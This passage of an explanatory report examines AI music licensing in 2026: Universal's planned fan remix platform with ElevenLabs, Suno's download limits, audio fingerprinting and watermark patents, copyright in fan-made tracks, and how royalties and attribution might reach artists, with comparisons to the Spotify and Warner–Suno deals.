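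Subscribers also can't release, sell or license a song until they have used a download on it. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) says the limits will make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". That would include people who generate thousands of songs, upload them to streaming services and use bots to play them for royalties. But Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio, the company's production software. Someone running such a fraud could easily afford $30 a month, so Suno will need other ways to catch them.

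Songs made on Suno can become eligible for distribution to streaming services through Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026).

Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer and a former Warner executive, defended this approach in a post called "Open Studios, not walled gardens". He argued that if the industry had tried to lock music into closed systems over the past 25 years, we would not have streaming as we know it, or bedroom producers with hit records. His streaming example is unconvincing, because Spotify succeeded even though subscribers can't take ordinary music files off the service. His point about producers is better, because someone who makes an original song with AI has much the same reason to want to release it as someone who makes one with a guitar.

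Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, suggested that fear of losing the market to unregulated foreign competitors was another reason for Warner to accept downloads. Users frustrated by a licensed service could move to an unlicensed one that pays artists nothing. Universal runs the same risk with ElevenLabs, particularly if fans can already make a similar remix with free software and keep the file.

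The two models are closer on remixes than the slogans suggest. Suno lets users rework one another's songs if the original user allows it, but they can use those remixes only for personal, non-commercial purposes, even with a Premier subscription. The mashup tool in Suno's v6 models combines a user's own songs, according to *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026). Suno is also developing fan experiences built around individual artists who opt in. These would be much closer to the ElevenLabs platform, but Suno has not said whether fans will be able to download what they make.

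### How much AI music has cost Universal so far

Universal's own figures from March 2026 make the threat from exported AI music look small. The ten most popular AI acts drew less than 0.015% of the streams among the top 50,000 acts in the United States. Ten average acts in that group would have drawn 0.02%, so even the leading AI acts were below average. Universal also said it had seen no material loss of royalties.

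Critics of closed platforms conclude that Universal is restricting fans to prevent a harm it can't find. The timing of the figures helps their argument. They date from March, when Suno's paying subscribers could still download as many songs as they liked, so they reflect a more open market than today's.

Universal credits the removal of fraudulent streams and the protections in its contracts with streaming services. Its 2024 dispute with TikTok shows what those protections involve. Nash told Billboard that TikTok had proposed paying for AI-generated content on the same basis as artists' music. Streaming royalties typically come out of a shared pool, so every payment for an AI track leaves less for everyone else. In a $1 billion pool, 0.015% of the streams would earn $150,000, and 10% would earn $100 million. When Universal returned to TikTok, it won terms meant to stop AI content from diluting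 its royalties.

That explanation is plausible, but it partly supports the critics. If fraud controls and contracts already keep the losses negligible, Universal has less need to stop fans from downloading their tracks.

A better defence is that the figures cover acts that release AI songs under their own names, while Nash's argument is about tracks that trade on a famous artist's songs. A fan's remix of a Taylor Swift single would start with Swift's audience, which an unknown AI country singer doesn't have. Universal's contractual protections may not cover such a remix, because Nash described them as applying to "pure AI content", and a remix with Swift's real vocals isn't purely AI. The figures also leave out every AI act below the top ten.

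So the March figures are good evidence that ordinary AI songs had not yet cost Universal much money, but only weak evidence about exported remixes. The companies could test the effect of exports by letting fans export versions of 100 songs but not of 100 similar ones, then comparing streams of the originals over six months.

### Which model the ElevenLabs platform is likely to follow

Fans probably won't be able to take their tracks off the platform, at least at first. In his January interview, Nash said that not every AI music service planned to keep tracks inside, "but the ones that we're supporting are planning on offering that". He also suggested that this was a major reason Universal had no deal with Suno. Universal seems unlikely to drop the condition eight months later for ElevenLabs, whose platform will let fans remix recordings by Universal's artists.

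ElevenLabs does not object to exports in general. Its *Eleven Music Model Specific Terms* allows some customers, depending on their plan, to distribute what they make to streaming services, though it bars them from building music libraries without written permission. But ElevenMusic already blocks downloads of tracks that reference other artists' songs, and extending that rule to the whole Universal platform would be a small change.

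ElevenLabs could compromise between a fully closed platform and free downloads. It could let fans share links that play only on its own site. It could also let them post 30-second clips on social media, which would give the artist some publicity without offering listeners a full substitute for the song. Or it could let a label pick the best fan-made tracks and release them officially.

A closed platform gives artists much more control over tracks after fans have made them. If a singer objects to a track or leaves the platform, ElevenLabs can delete the only proper copy. Fans could therefore lose months of work if they stop paying, the singer withdraws or ElevenLabs shuts the service. Suno lets people who cancel keep playing their songs on its free tier. ElevenLabs should tell fans before they subscribe whether it will do the same, given that Udio's users had two days to save their work.

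### How fingerprints and watermarks could catch exported tracks

Some tracks will leak from even a well-protected platform, so Universal will also want other services to recognise them. Services can do this with an audio fingerprint, a compact description of how a recording sounds. A common method finds the points in a spectrogram where the sound is strongest, pairs nearby points, and stores the two frequencies in each pair and the time between them.

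When someone uploads a file, the streaming service computes the same kind of pairs and looks them up in a database. A few pairs will match by chance, but if hundreds match one recording in the same order and with the same spacing, the file almost certainly contains that recording. The method works well despite noise, but changing the speed or pitch alters the numbers computed from the file and can cause simple versions to miss the match.

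Newer systems use a neural network trained to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar-sounding passages get similar lists. The Udio deal involves this kind of fingerprinting from a company called SoundPatrol, according to *AI Music With Major-Label Support*. Embeddings should be better at finding a song after heavy alteration, but they may also flag a song that only resembles another, so somebody has to decide how much similarity counts as a match.

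ElevenLabs will have a copy of every track fans make, so it can identify those tracks elsewhere more easily than a service trying to recognise any possible remix. It could fingerprint each track when it is finished and give the fingerprints to Spotify, YouTube and other services. If a fan recorded a track from their speakers and uploaded it, those services could match the recording to its fingerprint.

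A fingerprint can identify a track but can't show whether the fan had permission to upload it. This doesn't matter if the platform is closed, since every copy found elsewhere is unauthorised. If fans could export some tracks, an authorised remix and a pirated one might contain the same Universal vocal. To tell them apart, a streaming service would need a record of the permission, which a watermark in the audio could point to.

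Suno's terms similarly let it add a fingerprint, watermark or metadata showing which plan a song came from and whether the user was allowed to download it. Users may not remove these marks to disguise a song's origin, and they may not record or rip songs to get around the limits. Suno hasn't explained how it would catch someone who did.

### The patents of Music IP Holdings

Universal has helped design a more elaborate system. In July 2025 it announced a partnership with Liquidax Capital, a patent management firm, and the two formed Music IP Holdings to license patents on music and AI. Music Business Worldwide's *Inside the UMG-backed patent portfolio targeting AI music derivatives* examined three of the company's filings. Three of the inventors named on them work for Universal or its production music business.

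One filing uses the example of a vegetarian singer who doesn't want their voice or style in songs about eating meat. A fan's request to change one of that singer's songs might go through these steps:

1. The singer's label records the singer's preferences in advance and gives them to the platform.
2. A fan chooses the song and describes the change they want, perhaps in answer to questions from a chatbot.
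3. The platform checks the request before it generates any audio. A request for new lyrics about barbecued ribs would fail here.
4. The AI generates the track, and the platform checks it again. This matters because an innocent request for a song about a summer party could still produce a line about steak. A machine-learning model scores the track against the singer's preferences, and the platform can also apply fixed rules.
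5. If the track fails, the fan gets a report on what went wrong and can try again. If it passes, the platform adds a watermark, and an "authorization server" controls how the fan may use the track.
6. Streaming services and social networks that have agreed to do so scan uploads for the watermark and enforce the rules attached to it. A verified play can also trigger payments to the rights holders.

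The checks in steps 3 and 4 would spare a star from listening to thousands of tracks a day, but the star would have to trust a score. The platform will reject harmless jokes if it demands a very high score, and let through tracks the star would hate if it accepts a low one.

The watermark can also expire, which lets a rights holder withdraw permission later. This could be very effective on a closed platform, because the service can stop playing the track. It would do much less about an audio file on someone's laptop, which would still play after permission ended. Services that never agreed to scan for watermarks could also keep hosting the file.

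One of the filings describes playback only "within the approved media environment", which amounts to a walled garden, though the filings don't use that term. Music Week's *Udio and GRAI are the first AI platforms to license patents* reports Music IP Holdings' claim that its patents work "across both open and closed ecosystems". In an open system, a fan's remix could move to Spotify and earn money for the original singer. That would answer part of Nash's objection, because a singer who lost a listener to the remix would still be paid. Universal may therefore relax its position once it trusts the tracking.

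By August 2026, Music IP Holdings had more than 24 patents and over 50 pending applications. Its first licensees were Udio and GRAI, a social music service, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG-backed Music IP Holdings unveils AI music patent portfolio*. Scherer's (2026) *Music IP Holdings CEO says AI patent strategy favors licensing over lawsuits* reports that chief executive Daniel Drolet said later that month that the company was negotiating with other AI companies. No source links the patents to ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs would be a natural customer, but it could also build its own controls or use another supplier's.

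### Who could own a fan-made track

American copyright law gives fans much less than full ownership of what they make, because it protects only what a human being creates. In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't make someone the author of an AI system's output, since they leave too much of the result to the system. A fan who types "make this a country song" would therefore probably own nothing in the new version.

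Fans can own what they contribute to a track. A fan who writes a new verse owns the words, even if an AI model generates the vocals. If the fan sings the verse, they may also own that vocal recording. Someone who carefully chooses and arranges a dozen generated passages might own the arrangement, but not the passages.

Copyright also limits what people can own when they adapt someone else's work, especially without permission. Ferdinand Pickett built a guitar in the shape of the symbol that Prince used as his name, and sued when Prince appeared with a similar guitar. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that Pickett had no copyright in his version because Prince had never authorised him to make it.

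ElevenLabs' users should be in a better position than Pickett, since the platform's licences will presumably authorise their adaptations, but a fan's copyright would still cover only the new material. If the platform offered "Hurt" and a fan wrote a third verse for it, the fan would own that verse, and the existing owners would keep their rights in Reznor's song and Cash's recording. The fan would need permission from the owners of both to release the longer version, but could stop them from using the new verse without permission.

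Even if nobody owns the AI-generated parts of a track, other people can't freely copy the whole track. A remix contains Universal's recording and somebody's composition, and both remain protected. An entirely new performance also uses a protected composition, but if an AI model generated every sound, the recording may have no American copyright. This gives Universal another reason to keep such tracks on the platform, where it can rely on the service's terms.

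The answer could be different under British law, which protects some computer-generated works with no human author and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. That might be the fan who asked for the track or the company that built the system. The rule may not last, because the British government has consulted on abolishing it.

The platform's terms will probably matter more to most fans than these rules. Suno used to tell paying subscribers "you own the songs", but in late 2025 it changed this to say that they generally aren't considered the owners, according to Dynamoi's *Do I own my AI-generated music*. They may instead receive the right to use a song commercially. Suno now says that songs downloaded on paid plans "remain yours to use", which doesn't amount to a promise of ownership.

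Suno treats remixes differently. According to ConductAtlas' *Remix Output Jointly Owned with Remixer* (2026), its terms make each one a joint work, owned equally by the original user and the remixer "to the extent that copyright vests". If the law recognises no copyright in a remix, the two users have no copyright to share.

Universal is unlikely to accept equal ownership with fans, because a fan who spent two minutes changing the drums on a hit would own as much of the new version as the people who made the original. Fans will more likely get permission to play and share their tracks on the service, while Universal and the other rights holders keep everything they already own.

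Ownership of the fan's own words and singing is harder to settle. A label that wants to release a popular fan-made track officially will need the rights to them, and the simplest way to get these is to have every user sign them over on joining. If ElevenLabs' terms require this without offering payment, a fan whose verse helps make a hit may have no claim to any of the money.

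## How the money could reach artists and songwriters

Universal and ElevenLabs have not published payment terms, although ElevenLabs promised that artists and songwriters would be "fairly compensated". Outsiders therefore can't calculate what a singer will earn when a fan remixes their song, but they can work out which kinds of payment the contract might contain, who would take a share before the artist, and what similar deals suggest.

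### The possible payments

ElevenLabs would pay the rights owners, and most artists and songwriters would receive their money from those owners. Payments for a recording would normally go to the label, which would pay the artist a royalty under their recording contract. Payments for the composition would go to the publishers, sometimes through a collecting society, and then to the songwriters.

An advance is a lump sum that ElevenLabs would pay early and then deduct from the royalties it owes later. Suppose it advances Universal $10 million, but the platform generates only $6 million in royalties before the contract ends. Universal would usually not have to repay the other $4 million. No particular song earned that money, so Universal would have to decide whether to share it with artists and, if so, how to divide it.

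A training fee would pay for permission to train a model on Universal's music. Venable notes that training and output may require different permissions and different levels of compensation. Training fees are hard to divide because the model processes a whole catalogue at once, and a label might be tempted to treat the money as general income. *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*, which creators' organisations published in June, objects that the value created by artists' work "cannot be considered a general label asset".

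ElevenLabs could also pay a share of its subscription income into a pool and divide it according to how much fans used each song. Rights holders would earn more as the platform grew, but less if ElevenLabs cut its price. Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, prefers this kind of deal. He told an investor conference in March that Warner's AI deals are all "on a variable basis", unlike the flat fees that news publishers accept. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl talks Suno, AI, the value of music and more*, he argued that news has a shelf life of 24 hours and music one of 100 years.

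ElevenLabs could pay a fixed sum each time a fan made or played a track. This would protect artists from price cuts and free trials, but the company could lose money on enthusiastic fans. At five cents a remix, a subscriber who paid $10 a month and made 300 remixes in a month would cost it $15.

Finally, Universal might take shares in ElevenLabs. Shares can become very valuable, but they usually produce no cash for artists until the label sells them. When Taylor Swift signed with Universal in 2018, she said the company had agreed that if it ever sold its Spotify shares, it would distribute part of the proceeds to its artists without deducting what those artists owed it.

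Money from synthetic vocals could reach singers by a different route. Performers usually control the rights to their own voices, so ElevenLabs could pay a singer directly for each use of their cloned voice. If the singer's contract sends that income through the label, the label may take a share first.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the fan platform earns $1,000,000 in a month and ElevenLabs pays half of it to rights holders, who allocate 80% of that $500,000 to recordings and 20% to compositions. One song accounts for 2% of all use on the platform. Its artist has a 25% royalty, and its songwriters keep 80% of the composition's share.

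| Step | Recording | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Total for all songs | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| This song's 2% | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| The label or publisher keeps | $6,000 | $400 |
| The artist or songwriters are credited with | $2,000 | $1,600 |

The song accounts for 2% of use, which corresponds to $20,000 of the platform's revenue. ElevenLabs keeps half of that, and the label keeps three times as much as the artist. If three people wrote the song in equal shares, each gets about $533. An artist who wrote the song alone would be credited with $3,600.

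The result depends heavily on how the pool is split between recordings and compositions. If each received half, the artist's credit would fall to $1,250 and the songwriters' would rise to $4,000. ElevenLabs may already have to consider this split because Kobalt has the right to match record companies' terms.

The artist's contract matters just as much. Many older contracts have lower royalty rates. At 10%, the artist would be credited with $800 instead of $2,000 for the same amount of use by fans.

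#### If the artist still owes the label money

Labels commonly pay artists an advance and charge them for some costs, such as recording. They then keep the artist's royalties until these have repaid the advance and those costs, a practice called recoupment. Royalties credited on an artist's statement therefore aren't always paid out in cash.

If the artist in the example still owes $50,000, the label keeps the $2,000 and reduces the debt to $48,000. At that rate, and with no other income, the artist would take 25 months to clear the debt. The label would collect $200,000 from the song in that time, because only the artist's quarter counts towards repayment.

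The songwriters could still receive their $1,600, since publishers keep separate accounts. But songwriters may also have advances to repay, and some artists who write songs have contracts that let one company recover a single debt from both their recording and songwriting income.

Manatt lists recoupment among the questions artists should ask about Universal's AI deals. Universal could decide to pay all income from the fan platform in cash, whatever an artist owes. That would help artists with large debts most and make "share in the value" easier to believe.

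#### If fans use the song in mashups

A mashup uses at least two songs, and each has to be paid for. Suppose half of the song's use in the example comes from two-song mashups, and ElevenLabs divides the money for each mashup equally between the two songs. The song's effective share then falls from 2% to 1.5%, so the artist is credited with $1,500 and the songwriters with $1,200.

Equal division is simple but can be unfair. If a mashup contains three minutes of one singer's vocals and a five-second drum break from another record, the singer could reasonably ask for more than half. The second song's writers might get nothing for a plain drum break, even if its performer got paid. ElevenLabs could weight each contribution by length, but that could undervalue a short, famous riff that may be the main reason people listen.

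#### If Universal receives a flat training fee

Suppose ElevenLabs pays Universal a single fee of $1,000,000 to train on 200,000 recordings. If Universal divided the fee equally, each recording would earn $5, and an artist with a 25% royalty would get $1.25. If Universal divided it by popularity instead, a hit with 0.1% of the catalogue's streams would earn $1,000, and its artist would get $250 at the same royalty rate.

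Neither sum would grow if the platform became popular. A training fee paid on top of the monthly royalties would be a small bonus. If it replaced them, the artist would get $250 once instead of $2,000 a month.

### Working out whose music contributed

Every payment based on use needs attribution, which means working out which existing works contributed to a track and by how much. This is often easy on a remix platform, because a fan picks a song from a list and the software records the choice, so ElevenLabs knows whom to pay. The songs in a mashup are also known, but the companies have to agree how much each one counts.

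Working out who should be paid is much harder when a model generates something from what it learned in training. For example, a fan might keep a singer's vocals and ask for a new country backing. The steel guitar in that backing may be influenced by thousands of country records, none of which the fan chose.

The most direct way to measure one record's influence would be to train the model again without it and compare the results. For a million recordings, that would mean a million extra training runs, which no company could afford, so researchers use cheaper methods:

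- **Similarity:** Software compares the new track with the catalogue and credits the recordings that sound most like it. This works on a finished file, but resemblance does not prove influence. The closest match might be a record that the model never processed.
- **Influence estimates:** Software examines how each recording changed the model's internal numbers during training and estimates which changes mattered for the new track. This gets closer to cause and effect, but needs access to the model and its training data.
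- **Unlearning:** Engineers make a copy of the model "forget" the new track, then check which training recordings the copy now handles worse. Those recordings probably had the most to do with the track.

Researchers test an influence method by retraining a small model many times on different selections of music and checking whether the method correctly predicted how each selection would change the output. A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models perfectly, and a score near 0 means it did no better than chance. A good score on a small model may not carry over to a large one, and repeating the test at full size would be extremely expensive. No public accuracy figure appears to exist for any of these methods on a music generator as large as those ElevenLabs or Suno sells.

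Small errors matter because most shares are tiny. If $400,000 were divided among a million recordings, the average payment would be 40 cents. An error of 0.001% of the pool would be $4, ten times that average. The method might still be accurate enough to pay a whole label, because the errors across its recordings would partly cancel out, but too noisy to tell one guitarist's contribution from another's.

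In June 2026, Warner announced that it was acquiring Sureel AI, a start-up that tracks how AI systems use artists' work (Youbeat, *The Labels Struck the AI Deals*, 2026). Universal may hesitate to let a company owned by a rival decide how much its artists earn. An independent service would be easier for everyone to trust, especially if it let outsiders test its results.

A label could avoid attribution by dividing AI income according to each artist's share of ordinary streams. Kyncl expects this approach to give way to attribution as more people make music with AI. He argues that fans will mostly want to work with "familiar iconic content", so its owners will earn more. If a label had 30% of streams but its old hits supplied half of all fan remixes, attribution would raise its share of the pool from 30% to 50%. (Kyncl runs a company with a lot of old hits, so he has a reason to like this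 forecast.)

ElevenLabs could combine both methods, paying for remixes according to how often fans choose each song and dividing any training fee in proportion to streams. Artists would then know that the first payment followed actual use and the second was only a rough approximation.

### What Spotify has disclosed

Universal's agreement with Spotify, announced in May 2026, is the closest comparison, because both services will let fans rework songs by participating artists. It covers recordings and publishing, and Spotify will sell the tool as an add-on to its Premium subscription. The companies said artists and songwriters would earn money from the tool "on top of what they already earn on Spotify". They didn't disclose the financial terms or name any participating artists, according to Claims Journal's *Spotify Strikes Deal With Universal Music* (2026).

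In October, Music Business Worldwide, citing the Financial Times, reported that royalties from fan-made remixes would go to the artists behind the original songs. Spotify also plans to credit plays of a remix to the original track in its charts. It was considering a price of $4 to $5 a month but hadn't finalised it yet.

In one of the newspaper's examples, fans may be able to make a song sound as if a different artist were covering it. If the royalties go to the original artist, the plan leaves it unclear what the other singer gets for the use of their voice.

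It's also unclear how much of the money will be new. The monthly fee for the tool will be, but Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, described a different source of income when he told investors in September that a fan's remix "increases the share of the streaming pool that you get". All Spotify users will be able to play the remixes, even if they don't pay for the tool, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal* (2026).

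In a hypothetical pool of $1,000,000 covering 100 million plays, an artist with one million plays earns $10,000. If fans also play remixes of the artist's songs 100,000 times, the artist earns about $10,989, and the extra $989 comes from everyone else in the pool. The artist gains nothing if the remix plays replace 100,000 plays of the original songs.

So an artist who refuses to take part could lose a little income to those who agree. The loss would be trivial if few people played the remixes, but if many did, it could give reluctant artists a reason to join.

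Söderström presented the tool as a new source of income for artists from the 1980s and 1990s, who might otherwise have to hope that another musician covered their songs. Spotify and Universal have been meeting artists individually to persuade them to join, and current stars have reportedly been harder to sign than some veterans. This may be because they have more to lose from a bad remix and less need for extra streams. ElevenLabs may face the same problem. Its pool would be divided by use, so the few stars who joined could take most of the money.

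By the end of October, Spotify had also signed Merlin, Kobalt and Believe, and was still negotiating with Sony and Warner. Söderström said in August that Spotify didn't need every major label to launch.

### What Warner has disclosed about Suno

Warner's agreement with Suno offers a different kind of evidence because Suno already has paying customers. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported that Suno had more than 2 million subscribers and over $300 million in annual recurring revenue as of February. Annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in over a year if nobody joined or left. Kyncl calculated that this revenue came to $12.50 per subscriber per month.

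In September, Kyncl told Warner's staff that its artists and songwriters "will share in revenue" from those subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*. He described it as the first time they would earn money from people making music as well as listening to it.

Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) that from 9 September Suno would share part of its revenue with its partners, who were "responsible for figuring out how to distribute that capital". Warner chose which music to supply for training, but it hasn't published a formula for distributing the income. Artists whose records it left out might get nothing, or Warner might share the income among all its artists.

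Constantin was more pessimistic about the launch, writing that there was "no payment structure in place yet" for artists. Both accounts could be right. Warner can start passing on money from Suno's general subscriptions now, while Suno still has to work out how to pay artists who join its planned opt-in products.

| | Universal and Spotify | Warner and Suno |
|---|---|---|
| What users make | Covers and remixes of participating artists' songs | Mainly original songs |
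| What users pay | Possibly $4 to $5 a month, on top of Premium | About $12.50 a month on average |
| When rights holders start earning | After a launch planned for early 2027 | From 9 September 2026 |
| Rights holders' share | Not disclosed | An undisclosed part of Suno's revenue |
| How the money reaches artists | Reportedly as royalties to the original song's artist | Warner decides |

Artists can't tell from either deal how much they will earn from each dollar a fan spends. The Spotify plan ties the royalty to a particular song, so an artist could compare the number of remixes with the payment if Spotify and the label supplied both figures. Under the Suno deal, artists have to trust Warner's method of dividing the money.

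ElevenLabs will presumably follow Spotify's approach for remixes, because fans will choose the songs. If it also trains on Universal's catalogue, Universal could face the same problem as Warner.

### Disputes over fair pay

Universal's results for the last quarter of 2025 already included a "compensatory payment" under a licensing agreement with an AI music platform, according to Complete Music Update's *Lucian is the hostess with the mostess* (2026). Universal's finance chief, Matt Ellis, did not disclose the platform or the amount. The platform is probably Udio, since Universal settled with it that quarter.

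Universal has said its artists will share in the Udio settlement, but dividing that money raises the same problem as dividing a training fee. In Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026), the songwriter Tiffany Red, who wrote Zendaya's "Replay" while signed to Universal, asked what percentage she would get if the song had been used. To answer her, Universal would need to know whether Udio had copied "Replay" and decide what one song among a huge number was worth.

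The creators' organisations behind the June letter want companies to state what percentage of AI revenue goes to the creator, the label and the AI company. These figures would help artists check their payments. In the worked example, an artist who saw only the $2,000 couldn't tell whether it was correct. If ElevenLabs had recorded the song's share of use as 1.5% instead of 2%, the artist would lose $500 and have no way of noticing. To check the payment, they would need to know the platform's revenue, the rights holders' share, the split with publishers, the song's share of use and their own royalty rate. Manatt also asks when labels will account for the money, how artists can audit it, and whether artists will learn how often an AI platform uses their work.

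In Music Creators North America's *World's music creators unite in call for major label GenAI deal transparency*, the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance warned that the majors could copy a streaming model that "severely undervalued" composers and songwriters. Complete Music Update traces part of the trouble to the late 2000s, when the majors and Spotify devised that model without consulting others. Labels sometimes tell artists that difficult questions about pay should wait until new services have developed. Creators' groups reply that commitments will be easier to win before the money arrives. They are probably right, because those who benefit from an established split have little reason to renegotiate it.

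The labels' main reply, which the IFPI made to the June letter, is that their licences "return revenue to artists and songwriters", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse*. That is a fair point against AI companies that pay nothing, but it leaves out what share of the revenue artists will receive.

Labels also have a commercial reason to keep payments secret, since an AI company that knew what its rivals paid could demand the same price. But Universal could publish its policy towards artists without revealing what ElevenLabs had agreed to pay. It could say, for example, that it pays the normal royalty rate on all AI income, ignores unrecouped balances and divides training fees in proportion to streams.

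Session musicians are seeking payment through a lawsuit that the American Federation of Musicians filed against Universal and Warner in June. The union relies on a "new use" clause in its agreement with the labels. It says the clause entitles musicians to further payment when a label puts their recorded work to a new commercial use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians' union sues UMG and Warner Music* (2026). The union wants damages and a list of the recordings that the labels licensed for AI training. Universal and Warner argue that the existing agreement doesn't cover payment for AI, Planet Money reported.

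The case may depend on whether training resembles familiar new uses of a recording, such as putting it in a film. The musicians have a good argument that training is both new and commercial. The labels can reply that a film uses one identifiable recording, whereas a model learns from an enormous number, and that nobody negotiated a rate for that. Universal said the union had chosen to sue during their contract negotiations, and that the company would keep trying to resolve the matter through those talks. Negotiating a rate might suit both sides better than having a judge interpret an old clause.

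If the union won on that clause, Universal might also have to pay the players on a recording when it licensed the track for fan remixes on ElevenLabs' platform. The money would probably come out of the label's share first.

### How much money there may be to share

Universal's evidence that fans want these products comes largely from its own research. Its Insights team surveyed 28,000 people in 13 countries, and the company presented the results to investors in March 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* (2026) and Complete Music Update show that the figures come from different groups of respondents.

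| Finding | Result | Who it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Human creativity is essential to music | 79% | Consumers surveyed |
| Not interested in AI artists | 69%, against 11% interested | Music streamers |
| Want clear labels on AI-generated music | 76% | Music streamers |
| Want to be able to filter out AI-generated music | 67% | Music streamers |
| Interested in personalised playlists or customising music | 35% | 8,988 people open to AI in music |
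| Interested in AI restoring or remixing old recordings | 33% | The same 8,988 people |
| Interested in using AI to remix, reinterpret or personalise songs | 30% | The same 8,988 people |
| Interested in interactive or co-created music | 28% | The same 8,988 people |

The 30% figure is the most relevant to ElevenLabs, but it covers only the respondents Universal had classed as open to AI in music. It represents about 2,700 people, or just under 10% of the whole sample. Some of the other 19,000 respondents, whom Universal had classed as not open to AI in music, might also enjoy remixing a song.

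Universal has an interest in persuading investors that its AI deals will make money, and it did not share the survey's methods or exact questions when it presented the results. Fans who say they are interested in a product also may not pay for it every month. The survey is decent evidence that some fans like the idea, but it doesn't show how many will subscribe.

Kyncl says people spend more on entertainment they can interact with, and that fans spend about $0.25 an hour on recorded music, $0.50 on video and $5 on games, according to Complete Music Update's *Warner Music's Robert Kyncl is betting the company on an AI future*. But games differ from songs in many other ways, so making songs interactive won't necessarily raise spending towards $5 an hour. Suno's subscribers are better evidence that people will pay to make music, but they may not be a good guide to ElevenLabs' platform. Suno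 lets them download and sell original songs, which fans probably won't be able to do with remixes of Universal's recordings.

Spotify's proposed price gives a rough idea of the scale. Spotify had 293 million paying subscribers when it announced the Universal agreement. If 1% of them paid $4.50 a month for the remix tool, it would bring in about $158 million a year. If half of that went to rights holders, as in the worked example, participating labels, publishers, artists and songwriters would share $79 million. Even if Universal received all of that share, it would add less than 1% to the company's 2025 revenue of €12.5 billion. If 10% of subscribers paid, the share would be about $790 million, enough to start to matter.

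ElevenLabs has no comparable audience of music subscribers. It said in May that its annual recurring revenue had passed $500 million, according to Music Business Worldwide, but that revenue comes from a wide range of voice and audio products. A fan platform earning $1 million a month, as in the example, would add only about 2% to the total. Early payments to most participating artists are likely to be small, whatever rate the companies have agreed.
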